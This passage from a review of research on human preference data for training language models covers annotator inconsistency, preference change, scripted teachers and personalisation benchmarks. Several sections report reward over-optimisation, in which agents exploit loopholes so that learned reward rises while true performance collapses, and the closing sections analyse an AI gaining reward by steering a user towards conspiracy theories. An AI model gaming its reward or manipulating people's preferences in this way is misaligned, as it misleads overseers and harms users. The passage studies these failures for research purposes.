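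GPT-4o both labelled the training data and judged the results, so these win rates may overstate how well the method works. But it did both in every condition, so the difference between conditions comes from the options. On a hand-labelled sample, GPT-4o chose correctly 86% of the time for one scale and 78% for the other.

People's preferences differ, but the usual way of collecting them hides much of the difference. Developers can fix this without simulated people, because a real person's choice becomes informative once the options differ in ways that person cares about. Zhang and colleagues used the method to collect a new dataset, Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators, who are separate from the 15,000 people in the survey. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and the median annotator made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM. Even with the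 method, 40% of the sets in the earlier test contained no traditional answer. The method also reveals only the differences that the model writing the responses introduces.

### Disagreement that training can use

Disagreement between people is useful for personalised training only if each person's preferences are fairly stable. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, describe preference datasets by four properties that take this into account:

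- Disagreement between people is the share of comparisons on which users choose differently.
- Consistency within a person is how reliably someone makes the same choice again.
- Minority users are people who agree with the majority vote less than half the time.
- Room for personalisation is the gap between how well one pooled reward model can predict everyone's choices and how consistent people are with themselves.

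Dong and colleagues applied the framework to three datasets. Only Reddit TL;DR records human choices, each between two summaries of a Reddit post, and the researchers used the choices of the five annotators who had labelled the most. P-SOUPS is a simulated dataset whose personas have opposite tastes in expertise, detail and style. Personal-LLM uses eight existing reward models as simulated users.

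| Dataset | Users | Comparisons with any disagreement | Comparisons with at least 30% against the majority | Users' agreement with the majority vote | Consistency within a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS (simulated) | 6 | 100% | 98% | 51–59% | Perfect by design |
| Personal-LLM (simulated) | 8 | 87% | 16% | 33–93% | Perfect by design |
| Reddit TL;DR (human) | 5 | 49% | 27% | 81–87% | Unknown |

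Personalised training helped most on P-SOUPS, where the designers had built in the disagreement. On Personal-LLM, it helped the one clear minority user, who agreed with the majority only 33% of the time and for whom a pooled reward model worked badly. On the human data, nearly all the methods, including the pooled one, did about equally well. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *PRISM-X* that personalised training gained little over pooled training when real people judged the results.

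The human data has little room for personalisation partly because its annotators mostly agree, but it also lacks a figure for how consistent each annotator is, which matters just as much. Suppose the five annotators have identical tastes. On 57% of the comparisons, they all prefer the same summary but choose the other by mistake about once in thirty judgements. On the other 43%, the summaries are equally good and everyone chooses at random. If all five judge every comparison, they will disagree on 49% of them, at least two of the five will go against the majority on 27%, and each annotator will match the majority vote about 85% of the time. These figures fit the Reddit row of the table, even though the annotators' tastes are identical. Five annotators with lasting differences in taste could produce the same row, and only repeated judgements by the same people can distinguish the two cases.

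### Asking the same person twice

Few preference datasets deliberately ask people to judge the same pair of responses twice. One exception is *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like a chatbot to use what it remembers about them. Participants compared two responses to a query from their own ChatGPT history, and ten of them judged the same pairs again after three days. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The researchers had chosen pairs that differed substantially, so the choices were not especially close.

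As a rough guide, suppose each person has a stable preference and each judgement matches it with the same probability, a. Two judgements then agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², which is 68% when a is 80%. About one label in five would then be wrong, twice the error rate in the example of 10,000 comparisons, and each unusual comparison would supply roughly half as much evidence. Even a model that represented a person's preferences perfectly would predict only about 80% of that person's next labels. Ten people are too few to put much weight on the exact number.

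*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) has far more repetitions per person. Participants chose which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney, and saw some of the pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They hardly ever changed their answer on pairs where nearly everyone agreed. On controversial pairs they departed from their usual answer about 10 to 18% of the time, and they were less consistent on pairs they found difficult.

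On one of the controversial pairs, the choices split 53% to 47% between the two patients, yet participants picked their own more frequent choice 86% of the time on average. If everyone had chosen at random, that figure would have been about 59% over 20 repetitions. So most of the disagreement on this pair came from people who consistently preferred different patients. But a kidney decision involves only a few listed facts, and people may well be less consistent when they judge two long chatbot answers.

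Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings used in RLHF do not reflect genuine preferences. They searched PRISM for near-identical exchanges that the same person had rated more than once and found 683 pairs of ratings. In 136 of these pairs, about 20%, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They then classified by likely cause the 44 inconsistent pairs in which the prompt, response and model were identical.

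They attributed 57% of these cases to the participant having no preference. One participant typed "Hello", got a standard greeting, and rated it 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another 32%, the person seemed to have formed a preference on the spot. For example, someone gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because the answer seemed balanced on one day and evasive on the other. These percentages describe only the cases known to be inconsistent, not PRISM ratings in general. Participants also rated up to four answers side by side, so a greeting's score may partly depend on the greetings shown next to it.

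Inconsistent ratings can look like a difference in values. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Careless answers could explain at least part of the gap in scores, because someone who marks a 0–100 scale at random averages 50 and so seems more lenient than a careful rater on clearly harmful prompts. A personalised model would learn to treat this annotator as tolerant of harm, when the annotator may not have read the prompts.

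Annotators may not notice when their choice is recorded wrongly. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 50 annotators compared AI responses. Four times per annotator, the experimenters secretly replaced the response the annotator had chosen with the one they had rejected. Of the 50 annotators, 39 noticed none of the swaps, and some gave reasons that fitted the response they had rejected.

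Developers can reduce the noise by averaging over more people. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) estimates that moderate reliability takes three or four raters per item, and that good reliability takes about nine times as much annotation as a single rating. But averaging also removes people's real disagreements. To learn what one person wants, a developer needs that person to judge the same thing more than once.

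Some shifts in a person's choices reflect their circumstances rather than noise. Someone may want a blunt answer while shopping and a gentle one after a bad day at work. In *EpiPersona*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue that personalised reward models often confuse such passing circumstances with a person's lasting traits. A model that followed the circumstances would be adapting to the situation, though the person's underlying preferences may not have changed.

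### Change over weeks and years

Two ratings by the same person cannot show whether a preference has changed. If the score for an answer falls from 87 to 54, the person may have changed their mind or may only have been in a different mood. A lasting change would show up in later ratings, whereas noise would average out. Measuring change therefore takes several ratings before and after it, which makes studies long and expensive.

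The best evidence comes from a four-week randomised trial with 2,028 UK adults. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal activations of a Llama model to make it more or less relationship-seeking. The warmer versions joked, expressed feelings and took a personal interest in the user, while the colder ones were formal and distant. Each participant talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday and rated it after each conversation.

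In the first session, participants rated the warm, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. People gradually found the warm versions less engaging and the cold ones more engaging, at about the same rate. Ratings of the two kinds' helpfulness did not diverge over the month. This suggests that people's tastes in an assistant's manner can shift within weeks while their judgements of its usefulness remain stable, and that labels from a single session overstate how much people will enjoy a warm assistant later.

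For the argument about adaptive alignment, though, the change is modest. The warm versions were still ahead in week four, so the average user's first choice would have been the same as in week one. Each participant used only one version, so the trial cannot show how many would have switched. A model could also handle this kind of change without being adaptive, by following a fixed rule to become less charming over the weeks.

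The longest record comes from PRISM-X, for which Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 of the PRISM participants after nearly two years. In that time, the share who used language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%. When shown the description of ideal AI behaviour they had written in 2023, 92% of participants agreed that it still reflected their preferences, though just under half edited it, mostly in small ways. Requests for personalised guidance were the only theme to become significantly more common, rising from 42% to 50% of participants.

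These results suggest that people's general wishes for AI change slowly, but the method probably makes them look more stable than they are. It is easy for participants to agree with their own earlier words, and if annotators will accept a choice they never made, some participants may have accepted a description they would no longer write. The descriptions are also broad, so someone could want accurate and professional answers in both years but have come to dislike long lists or constant apologies. In the original PRISM data, the qualities people called important in the survey were only weakly related to the ones they gave as reasons for their choices in conversation. The returning participants held new conversations with new models, so their ratings don't show whether they would still choose the responses they chose in 2023.

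Other studies that follow people over time mostly measure something other than how people want an AI to behave. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a 28-day study run with OpenAI, found that daily conversations with an AI made people more inclined to discuss personal matters with AI and less inclined to discuss them with humans, but only if the conversations were personal. That is a change in whom people want to talk to, not in how they want the AI to behave. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) followed 992 people through five days of relationship advice from a chatbot. It measured their views of the chatbot's competence, usefulness and closeness, which changed mainly through repeated use, whether or not the chatbot had personal information about them. Five days is also too short to see much change in what people want.

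People's preferences differ enough to train a model to treat people differently, provided that the options reveal those differences and the records show who made each choice. The claim that human data varies too little is therefore mostly wrong about differences between people, but it holds up much better for change over time. PRISM was completed within a single month, and none of these studies tracks the same people's choices between the same kinds of responses for long enough to show a lasting reversal. People's preferences may be stable, or researchers may not have gone back to ask. Either way, such data would give a model very few examples of people whose preferences changed. Chatbot companies may have more examples in their users' histories, but a change in preference would be hard to distinguish there from a change of topic or mood.

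## Experiments in which the true preference is known

With a scripted teacher, an experimenter knows the true preference behind each choice, which can't be observed in a real person. The experimenter can therefore compare the reward a model learned with the reward it should have learned, give the teacher one flaw at a time, and repeat a training run as often as the budget allows. Several research groups have run the same training with scripted and human teachers to see whether the results also hold for people.

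### People and scripts on the same tasks

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on eight simulated robot tasks, using either 700 comparisons from people or 350, 700 or 1,400 from a script that always chose the clip with more true reward. On all but one task, 700 human comparisons trained the agents about as well as 350 to 700 scripted ones, depending on the task. The exception was a four-legged robot called Ant, which learned better from people. People were instructed to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this turned out to be a useful hint.

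In Atari games, agents trained on 5,500 human labels usually did as well as agents trained on the same number of scripted labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as those trained on 3,300 scripted labels. Human labels worked better than scripted ones in the driving game Enduro, where an agent acting at random rarely passes another car and the annotators rewarded any progress towards passing one. These comparisons are rough because each human result comes from a single run, while each scripted result is an average of three or five runs.

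Scripted labels also let Christiano and colleagues remove parts of their method one by one and retrain the agents. In one test, they collected all the labels at the start of training instead of throughout. Some agents learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score any, which led to endless volleys.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) used scripted labels to work out why agents fail. An agent trained on human labels may play badly because the reward model didn't fit the labels, the agent didn't maximise the learned reward, the annotator made mistakes, or the annotator wanted something other than a high score. Labelling with a script that follows the game's score rules out both annotator problems, so the fault must lie with the reward model or the agent. To see which, they plotted the learned reward against the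 true score. In most of their nine games, the reward learned from scripted labels followed the true score reasonably well.

The same plots showed what the human annotators had taught. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator marked down clips in which the character died, although dying doesn't reduce the game score, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent was sometimes better off dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. More careful labelling wouldn't have helped in these cases, because the labels correctly expressed the annotators' goal, which differed from the game score.

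Human labelers also made ordinary mistakes, at a rate of 5 to 10%. To measure the effect, Ibarz and colleagues added errors to the scripted labels at various rates. Errors at the human rate did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge, so they explain part of the poor result with human labels in that game and not much in the others.

In another test, the researchers froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agents found loopholes, and the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed. Without the game score, the rising predicted reward would have looked like success. The loopholes didn't persist when the annotator kept labelling during training, because new labels could mark the new behaviour as bad.

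### A teacher with adjustable flaws

A perfect script is an unrealistic stand-in for a person, so Lee and colleagues built B-Pref around a teacher whose flaws an experimenter can switch on separately. It compares two clips of H steps each, with a true reward r at every step, and applies four rules in order:

1. If neither clip's total reward reaches a threshold, the teacher skips the question.
2. If the two totals differ by less than a second threshold, it declares a tie.
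3. Otherwise it chooses a clip at random, with probabilities that depend on the rewards.
4. With probability ε, it then records the opposite of its choice.

The probabilities in the third rule are

P(clip i over clip j) = exp(β × S(i)) / (exp(β × S(i)) + exp(β × S(j)))

where S(i) is the sum over the clip's steps of γ^(H − t) × r(t). This is the Bradley-Terry formula with two additions. The number β sets how reliable the teacher is. At β = 0 it tosses a coin, and as β grows it comes to choose the higher sum every time. The discount γ makes the teacher short-sighted. At γ = 1 every step counts equally, while a smaller γ gives less weight to steps further from the end of the clip.

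For example, suppose clip A earns rewards of 10, 0 and 0 over three steps, and clip B earns 0, 0 and 9. A perfect teacher adds them up and chooses A, by 10 to 9. A short-sighted teacher with γ = 0.9, the setting Lee and colleagues used, weights the three steps by 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Clip A is then worth 8.1 and clip B is worth 9, so this teacher chooses B. An unreliable teacher with β = 1 chooses A 73% of the time without the discount and 29% of the time with it. The discount has a larger effect in longer clips. Over 50 steps, the first step would count for about 0.6% as much as the last.

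The two sources of random error also differ in whether the error rate depends on how close the clips are. With β = 1, the teacher picks the worse clip 27% of the time when the sums differ by 1, but less than 1% of the time when they differ by 5. With ε = 0.1 and no other flaw, it is wrong 10% of the time, however obvious the answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model used in training, errors are more likely on close calls, so a wrong label on an obvious pair is more misleading.

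Lee and colleagues compared two training methods on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, using a perfect teacher and five teachers with one flaw each. They ran each combination of method, task and teacher ten times, for a total of 480 training runs, which hardly anyone could afford with human annotators. They scored each run by dividing the true reward the agent earned by the reward earned by an agent trained directly on the true reward.

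Unlike wrong labels, some of the teachers' flaws helped. On a hard task with a four-legged robot, the teachers that skipped questions or declared ties were more useful than the perfect one. This may be because a perfect teacher has to pick a winner even when two clips are almost equally good, and the reward model then learns a distinction that hardly matters. In another test on the same robot, agents learned most from questions where the reward model's predictions were uncertain, even though the teacher declared more ties on them.

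Lee and colleagues chose which flaws to simulate and how large to make them, and they tested only one flaw at a time. A real annotator may be short-sighted, careless and undecided at once.

### Checking scripted teachers against a crowd

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, compared labels from an error-free script with labels from a crowd of 2,033 people. They trained a simulated two-legged walker to stand, walk and run. Fifty people judged each pair of clips, and the majority answer became the label. The agents received labels in ten rounds, the last at step 190,000 of 500,000. The table shows each agent's reward as a share of the reward earned by an agent trained on the true reward.

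| Task | First-round labels on which crowd and script matched | Crowd, to step 190,000 | Script, to step 190,000 | Crowd, after step 190,000 | Script, after step 190,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 71% | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 75% | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 58% | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

While labels were still arriving, agents trained by people and by the script performed almost equally well. After that, the script-trained agents did better, especially at standing. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people struggle to guide an agent once both clips look nearly right, whereas a script can still measure a tiny difference in reward.

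In the first round, the crowd and the script labelled the same clips. Agents trained briefly on the crowd's labels did better on all three tasks than those trained on the script's, including running, where the two sets of labels agreed least. The crowd often called a tie, which the script never did. Metcalf and colleagues think these ties explain the advantage. That explanation fits what Lee and colleagues found with the four-legged robot.

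Agreement among the annotators was a poor guide to how useful their labels were. It was low in the first round, when the crowd's labels worked better than the script's, and moderate in the last, just before the agents trained on the crowd's labels fell behind those trained on the script's. For standing and walking, training only on the pairs with the most agreement also gave worse results than training on a random selection of pairs.

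The comparison favours the script in one respect, because Metcalf and colleagues scored every agent by the script's own reward function. An agent that stood in a way people liked could still score badly. People's labels, and perhaps their idea of the task, did differ from the reward function in places. The "walk" that the agent learned from the crowd was a run, with both feet off the ground at once.

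Metcalf and colleagues tested only one training method, so their results can't show whether methods would rank the same with scripted labels as with human ones. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence. It compares a new method with two versions of an older one that first learns a reward model. The two versions differed only in the algorithm that trained the agent, which was conservative Q-learning in one and implicit Q-learning in the other. With human labels on six movement tasks, the new method averaged 79 points, the implicit version 68 and the conservative version 62. With scripted labels, the new method was still the best on average and the implicit version did about as well as before, but the conservative version did much worse.

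The winner was therefore the same under both teachers, but the gaps differed in size. With human labels, the conservative version beat the implicit one on two of the six tasks. A researcher with only scripted labels might have dropped the conservative version as a clear failure. An and colleagues conclude that researchers should not treat the two kinds of teacher as interchangeable.

### Simulated judges for language models

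Robots and games have reward functions, but there is no formula for a good chatbot answer, so Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) used language models as judges in *AlpacaFarm*. They wrote 13 prompts for several models, including GPT-4, and varied the formats and examples so that the judges would disagree with one another somewhat as people do. They also flipped 25% of the training labels at random to imitate people's inconsistency. The simulated labels were about 45 times cheaper than crowdworkers' labels.

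The true preference is known here only in the sense that an experimenter can get the 13 judges' verdicts on any two answers, though nobody can write down the preference itself. Dubois and colleagues scored the trained models using the same judges without the flipped labels, and treated those verdicts as the truth.

AlpacaFarm was designed to find out which training methods work best, not to produce a good model. Simulated judges scored models trained on simulated preferences, and people scored models trained with the same methods on human preferences. Each model's score was the share of its answers that beat those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model. Across eleven models, the simulated and human rankings had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 means an identical order.

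That figure includes models that Dubois and colleagues did not train, such as GPT-4 near the top and the untuned LLaMA 7B at the bottom, which nearly any judge would put in the right order. Without such models the correlation was 0.94, the value for a ranking of six models in which two neighbours swap places. The agreement is good, but it was measured on very few methods, all applied to one small base model and simple requests.

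The simulator needed the added noise to reproduce what happens with human labels. A single GPT-4 prompt without the noise failed to do so, even though it agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%). With human labels, training a model harder against its reward model improved the answers up to a point and then made them worse. The 13 noisy judges reproduced this decline, but the single prompt did not. With the single prompt, picking the best of 1,024 answers also looked much better than proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, while people preferred the PPO model. Dubois and colleagues suspect that human inconsistency makes the reward model less accurate, so a simulator without it understates the risk of training too hard against the reward model.

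### Agreeing on methods without agreeing on wants

The correlation of 0.98 between the two rankings of methods shows only that a method's strength doesn't depend much on whose preferences it learns. The correlation could be this high even if the simulated judges and people wanted opposite things. Suppose people like short answers and the simulated judges like long ones. A strong training method will produce short answers from the human labels and long answers from the simulated labels, and each group will rate highly the answers trained on its own labels. A weak method will please neither group, so the two rankings will match perfectly.

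In AlpacaFarm, simulated preferences led to the right choice of training method but produced a model that people liked no better than the one it started from. PPO was the best of the trained models in both the simulated and the human rankings. But when people judged the PPO model trained on the noisy simulated labels, it won only 43% of comparisons against Davinci003. The model had won 44% before any preference training, and PPO trained on human labels won 55%.

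The noise that made the simulation a better test of methods seems to have made it a worse source of training data. Different preferences were probably not the main reason, since both the crowdworkers and the simulated judges favoured longer answers, and PPO trained on labels from the single GPT-4 prompt had a 50% win rate with human judges. In a summary of the project, Dubois and colleagues warn that moving a model directly from simulated judges to real people can be "brittle". So even if AI labels rank methods correctly, they may not be able to replace human labels in a product.

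The AlpacaFarm methods also all used pooled training. Their ranking doesn't show which method would work best for users who want different things.

### Measuring over-optimisation with a gold reward model

The decline that Dubois and colleagues saw is called over-optimisation. A reward model only approximates what its labellers want, and a language model trained hard enough against it will produce answers that the reward model scores too highly. For instance, if the longer answers in the reward model's training data tend to be better, it learns to reward length, and the language model then writes answers far longer than anyone wants. Measuring over-optimisation with human labellers would take new labels at every stage of training.

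Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided that cost by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They used most of those labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked its gold score, which the optimisation never used.

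The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. As n grows, the chosen answers move further from what the model would ordinarily write. Gao and colleagues measured this distance, d, as the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and found that the gold score follows

R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

α reflects how fast the answers improve at first, and β (unrelated to the β in B-Pref) reflects how fast the proxy's errors offset that improvement. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, and all the improvement is gone by d = 5. For reinforcement learning they found a similar curve, d × (α − β × log d). They worked out the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

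Larger proxies and more labels both raised the gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons even the larger proxies did little better than chance. In these experiments, the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model had only the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings.

When real people supply the labels, there is a gap between the reward model and the labels, and another between the labels and what people actually want. An annotator may choose an answer that only appears to do what they asked. Gao and colleagues point out that their experiment measures only the first gap. The gold and proxy models are also similar neural networks and may make the same mistakes, in which case over-optimisation could be worse with real people than the experiment's curves suggest.

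Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the gold score depends on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. If M is the number of comparisons and K is how far training may move the model, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the achievable improvement grows roughly as

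√(min(log M, K))

The formula treats training as a search for the best answer in a random sample. The tallest of 100 people is usually taller than the tallest of 10, but each further increase in height takes many more people. Similarly, a 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by only about 40%. The formula also implies that developers should let a model move further from its starting point as they collect more data, but only in proportion to log M, because exceeding that limit risks over-optimisation.

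For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold scores, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve in plain log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for sharply diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The improvement still grew in nearly the same way when Aouad and colleagues added noise by drawing labels at random from Bradley-Terry probabilities, which changed about a third of the labels.

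Aouad and colleagues leave a test with human preferences to future work. Their 300,000 comparisons come from a single gold model with fixed preferences, so the formula describes the gain from more data about the same preferences, not from data about different ones.

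## Testing adaptation with planted differences and planted change

Human data includes many people with different preferences but very few whose preferences changed, so experimenters studying adaptation often create this variation themselves. Some give simulated users opposing preferences and check whether a model serves each user. Others change the users' preferences partway through and check whether the model adapts.

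### Users with opposed wishes

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, built a population of simulated users whose opposing tastes cancel out. They chose seven attributes of an answer, such as length, formality and politeness, and gave each two opposite traits. They created one user for each possible pair of traits from different attributes, 84 in all. For example, one user likes long, formal answers, and another likes concise, rude ones. GPT-4o was told each user's two traits and, playing that user, chose between two answers to each of 100 prompts.

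Twelve of the 84 users want long answers, twelve want concise ones, and the other 60 have no trait about length. A pooled reward model can still learn what all the users like, but the traits don't favor either length overall. The same holds for the other six attributes.

A separate reward model for each user would avoid this problem, but it needed more than 500 comparisons from one person to perform well. Shenfeld and colleagues instead used reward factorisation, in which all users share a set of base scores and differ only in the weight they give to each:

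r(user, answer) = λ1 × φ1(answer) + λ2 × φ2(answer) + … + λJ × φJ(answer)

The base scores φ are the same for everyone, but each user has their own weights λ. Suppose φ1 measures length and φ2 measures formality. Answer X scores 2 on length and −1 on formality, and answer Y scores 0 and 1. If a user's weights are 1 and 0.5, the weighted total is 1.5 for X and 0.5 for Y, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 73% chance of choosing X. If the weights are −1 and 0.5, the totals are −2.5 and 0.5, and the chance falls to 5%.

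The system learns the base scores from the record of who chose what, without being told which qualities matter. For a new user, it only has to find the weights, which it does by asking about the pairs with the most uncertain predictions. Fifteen such questions were as useful as more than 40 random ones. With fewer than ten replies from a new user, the factorised model predicted that user's choices 10 to 15% better than the pooled model did. It also improved the win rate of the answers by over 25%.

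However, the new users only combined familiar traits in new ways, so they are a weak test of adaptation. A factorised model can represent any mixture of its base scores, but nothing else. If a user wants answers that rhyme and no base score measures rhyme, the model can't represent that preference, however the scores are weighted.

Something like this may have happened when Shenfeld and colleagues tried the base scores from the 84 simulated users on 28 volunteers. Overall, personalised answers beat GPT-4o's ordinary ones 67% of the time. Some volunteers chose the personalised answer almost every time, but others were close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that their small set of attributes may have missed what the indifferent volunteers cared about.

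### Role-played populations

Users with two traits are much simpler than real people. In *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) created 1,586 fuller personas from US census records, adding personality scores, core values and quirks. GPT-4 filled in the open-ended details and removed self-contradictory profiles. The prompts were 3,868 controversial questions from PRISM. Castricato and colleagues matched personas to prompts at random so that a model could not simply learn which kind of person tends to raise which topic.

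PERSONA assigns its 317,200 preference labels by rule. GPT-4 answers a prompt without seeing the persona, then rewrites the answer to reflect the persona's values, and the dataset records that the persona prefers the rewrite. A model playing the persona agreed with this label 96% of the time. But because the preferred answer is always the rewrite, a pooled model could match the labels by learning to recognise rewritten answers, without using any information about the user.

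Castricato and colleagues also asked 80 people to imitate 20 of the personas and compared their choices with those of language models. GPT-4's agreement with the human participants was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This suggests that people and GPT-4 interpret a description in much the same way, though it doesn't show that a real person who fits the description would make the same choices.

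Shenfeld and colleagues applied this protocol to real people's profiles by having GPT-4o judge as 1,500 PRISM participants, using each one's survey answers as the persona. They could not use PRISM's own ratings, because factorisation needs several people to judge the same answers and each PRISM participant held separate conversations. GPT-4o judged each pair as 50 different participants, which gave about 110,000 labels. Recognising the rewritten answer helps the judge less here, because most of the 50 profiles are not the one it was written for.

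Personalisation helped less in this population. The factorised model improved the win rate over the pooled model by around 10%, compared with over 25% for the users with planted traits. It still won 77% of comparisons against default answers after a user had given five answers, and 80% after ten. Answers produced with the instructions that PRISM participants had written for themselves won only 62%. However, a language model judged these comparisons, and the participants might have preferred the answers that followed their own instructions.

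### Ratings that flip

These users' preferences never change. In *PEARL*, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) planted a change in PRISM's human ratings. They trained a small network to predict how a user would rate a response, then inverted all the ratings of 25%, 50% or 75% of the users, so that an answer with the top mark now had the bottom mark, and vice versa.

The network picks one of four existing responses for each user. It receives only the user's rating of that response, with no notice of the flip. It has adapted if its picks earn high ratings from users after the flip. The table shows average ratings at the end of the experiment, on a scale from 0 to 1. A perfect selector would score 0.875.

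| Users whose ratings flipped | Random choice | Network never updated | Network updated, always picks its favourite | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.548 | 0.604 | 0.631 | 0.651 |
| 50% | 0.542 | 0.541 | 0.601 | 0.641 |
| 75% | 0.537 | 0.480 | 0.621 | 0.667 |

The network that stopped learning before the flip is a small example of fixed alignment. When most users had flipped, it did worse than random choice, because it confidently picked what they now disliked. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy prove that the expected loss of any such selector is at least

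share of users flipped × interactions since the flip × average gap

where the gap is the difference between a flipped user's ratings of the new best response and the old one. With half the users flipped and an average gap of 0.4, the loss is at least 200 rating points over 1,000 interactions, and it keeps growing at that rate.

Updating the network helps, but a network that always picks its favourite may never discover that a user has started to like something it keeps rejecting. PEARL therefore picks the response with the highest value of

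predicted rating + γ × recent error for this user × uncertainty about this response

where γ is a constant that controls how much PEARL experiments. The recent error is a running average that gives 70% of the weight to the latest prediction. If it stood at 0.1 and the next prediction is off by 0.6, it rises to 0.45, and PEARL starts trying responses it is unsure about. When its predictions improve, it goes back to picking favourites. This cost very little when nobody's ratings had flipped, with PEARL scoring 0.681 and the network that always picks its favourite 0.684.

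PEARL also raises its uncertainty estimate only for the kind of response it got wrong. If a user who liked short, formal answers begins to want long ones, PEARL should relearn the length preference without forgetting the formality preference. When preferences were flipped for half the users, the best of the methods that only discard old data scored 0.560, barely above random choice.

Unlike that example, the planted change inverts a user's whole scale, so a person who valued accurate answers may now prefer inaccurate ones. The change is partial only in that some users flip and others don't. PEARL may have done better with 75% of users flipped than with 50% because a single inverted rule then fitted most of the population. PEARL also recovered best in a separate simulation with ten artificial users and known tastes, but the change there was again a complete flip, this time for every user.

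### One century at a time

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) based the changes in *ProgressGym* on history. They trained versions of Llama 3 further on text from each century from the 13th to the 21st and used the resulting models as stand-ins for people of those periods. An AI model then moves forward one century at a time, training at each step on preference labels from that century's stand-in.

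A test called Follow measures how closely the AI model keeps up with the stand-in. Qiu and colleagues asked both of them thousands of questions about moral dilemmas and world views, and reduced each one's answers to a profile of 19 numbers. The score for each century is the cosine similarity of the two profiles, which is 1 if they have the same proportions, and the total is the sum over the centuries. Retraining with DPO on each century's labels scored 7.03. Ordinary RLHF scored 3.58, or 4.28 when restarted from the original model each time.

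The benchmark results include no model that kept its first century's values throughout, so it is hard to tell how closely a model that scored 7.03 followed the changes in values. The stand-ins for different centuries quite possibly hardly differ, since all of them began as modern language models, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they have limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. If so, a model that never changed its values would score nearly as well. Qiu and colleagues describe the results as exploratory.

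Another test, Predict, scores the AI model on how close it is to the values of later centuries. Some of the methods extend the trend in past labels and train on the forecast. With DPO, retraining on current labels scored higher even on this test, 31.7 against 30.1 for the more sophisticated forecast. A model that succeeded at Predict wouldn't be adaptive in the sense used here, because it would pursue what people will want later, whether or not they want it now.

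### When the model can change what people want

In Follow and in the PEARL experiment, preferences change on a schedule, regardless of what the model does. ProgressGym's third test, Coevolve, trains the human stand-in on the AI model's outputs, so that each influences the other. It then compares the stand-in's values with the actual course of history. The runs that finished scored between 36.5 and 39.0, a range too narrow to show much about which method influences people best.

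Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, worked out which behaviour different goals would reward when people's preferences can change. In their formal model, a person's cognitive state, which covers their preferences, beliefs and emotions, determines how they evaluate what the AI does. The AI's actions can change that state, so a designer has to decide which state's evaluations count.

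In one of their examples, an AI can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates this at −100, but exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates further exposure at +100. In a simple form of adaptive alignment, the AI maximises the sum of Bob's ratings, each made in his state at the time. Over three steps, constant exposure gives a total of −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the AI gains by converting him, and it gains more the further ahead it plans.

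Under the fixed alternative, the AI evaluates everything by Bob's initial state. If he starts out disliking conspiracy theories, the AI leaves him alone. But if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the AI keeps him one and draws him back in if he later loses interest.

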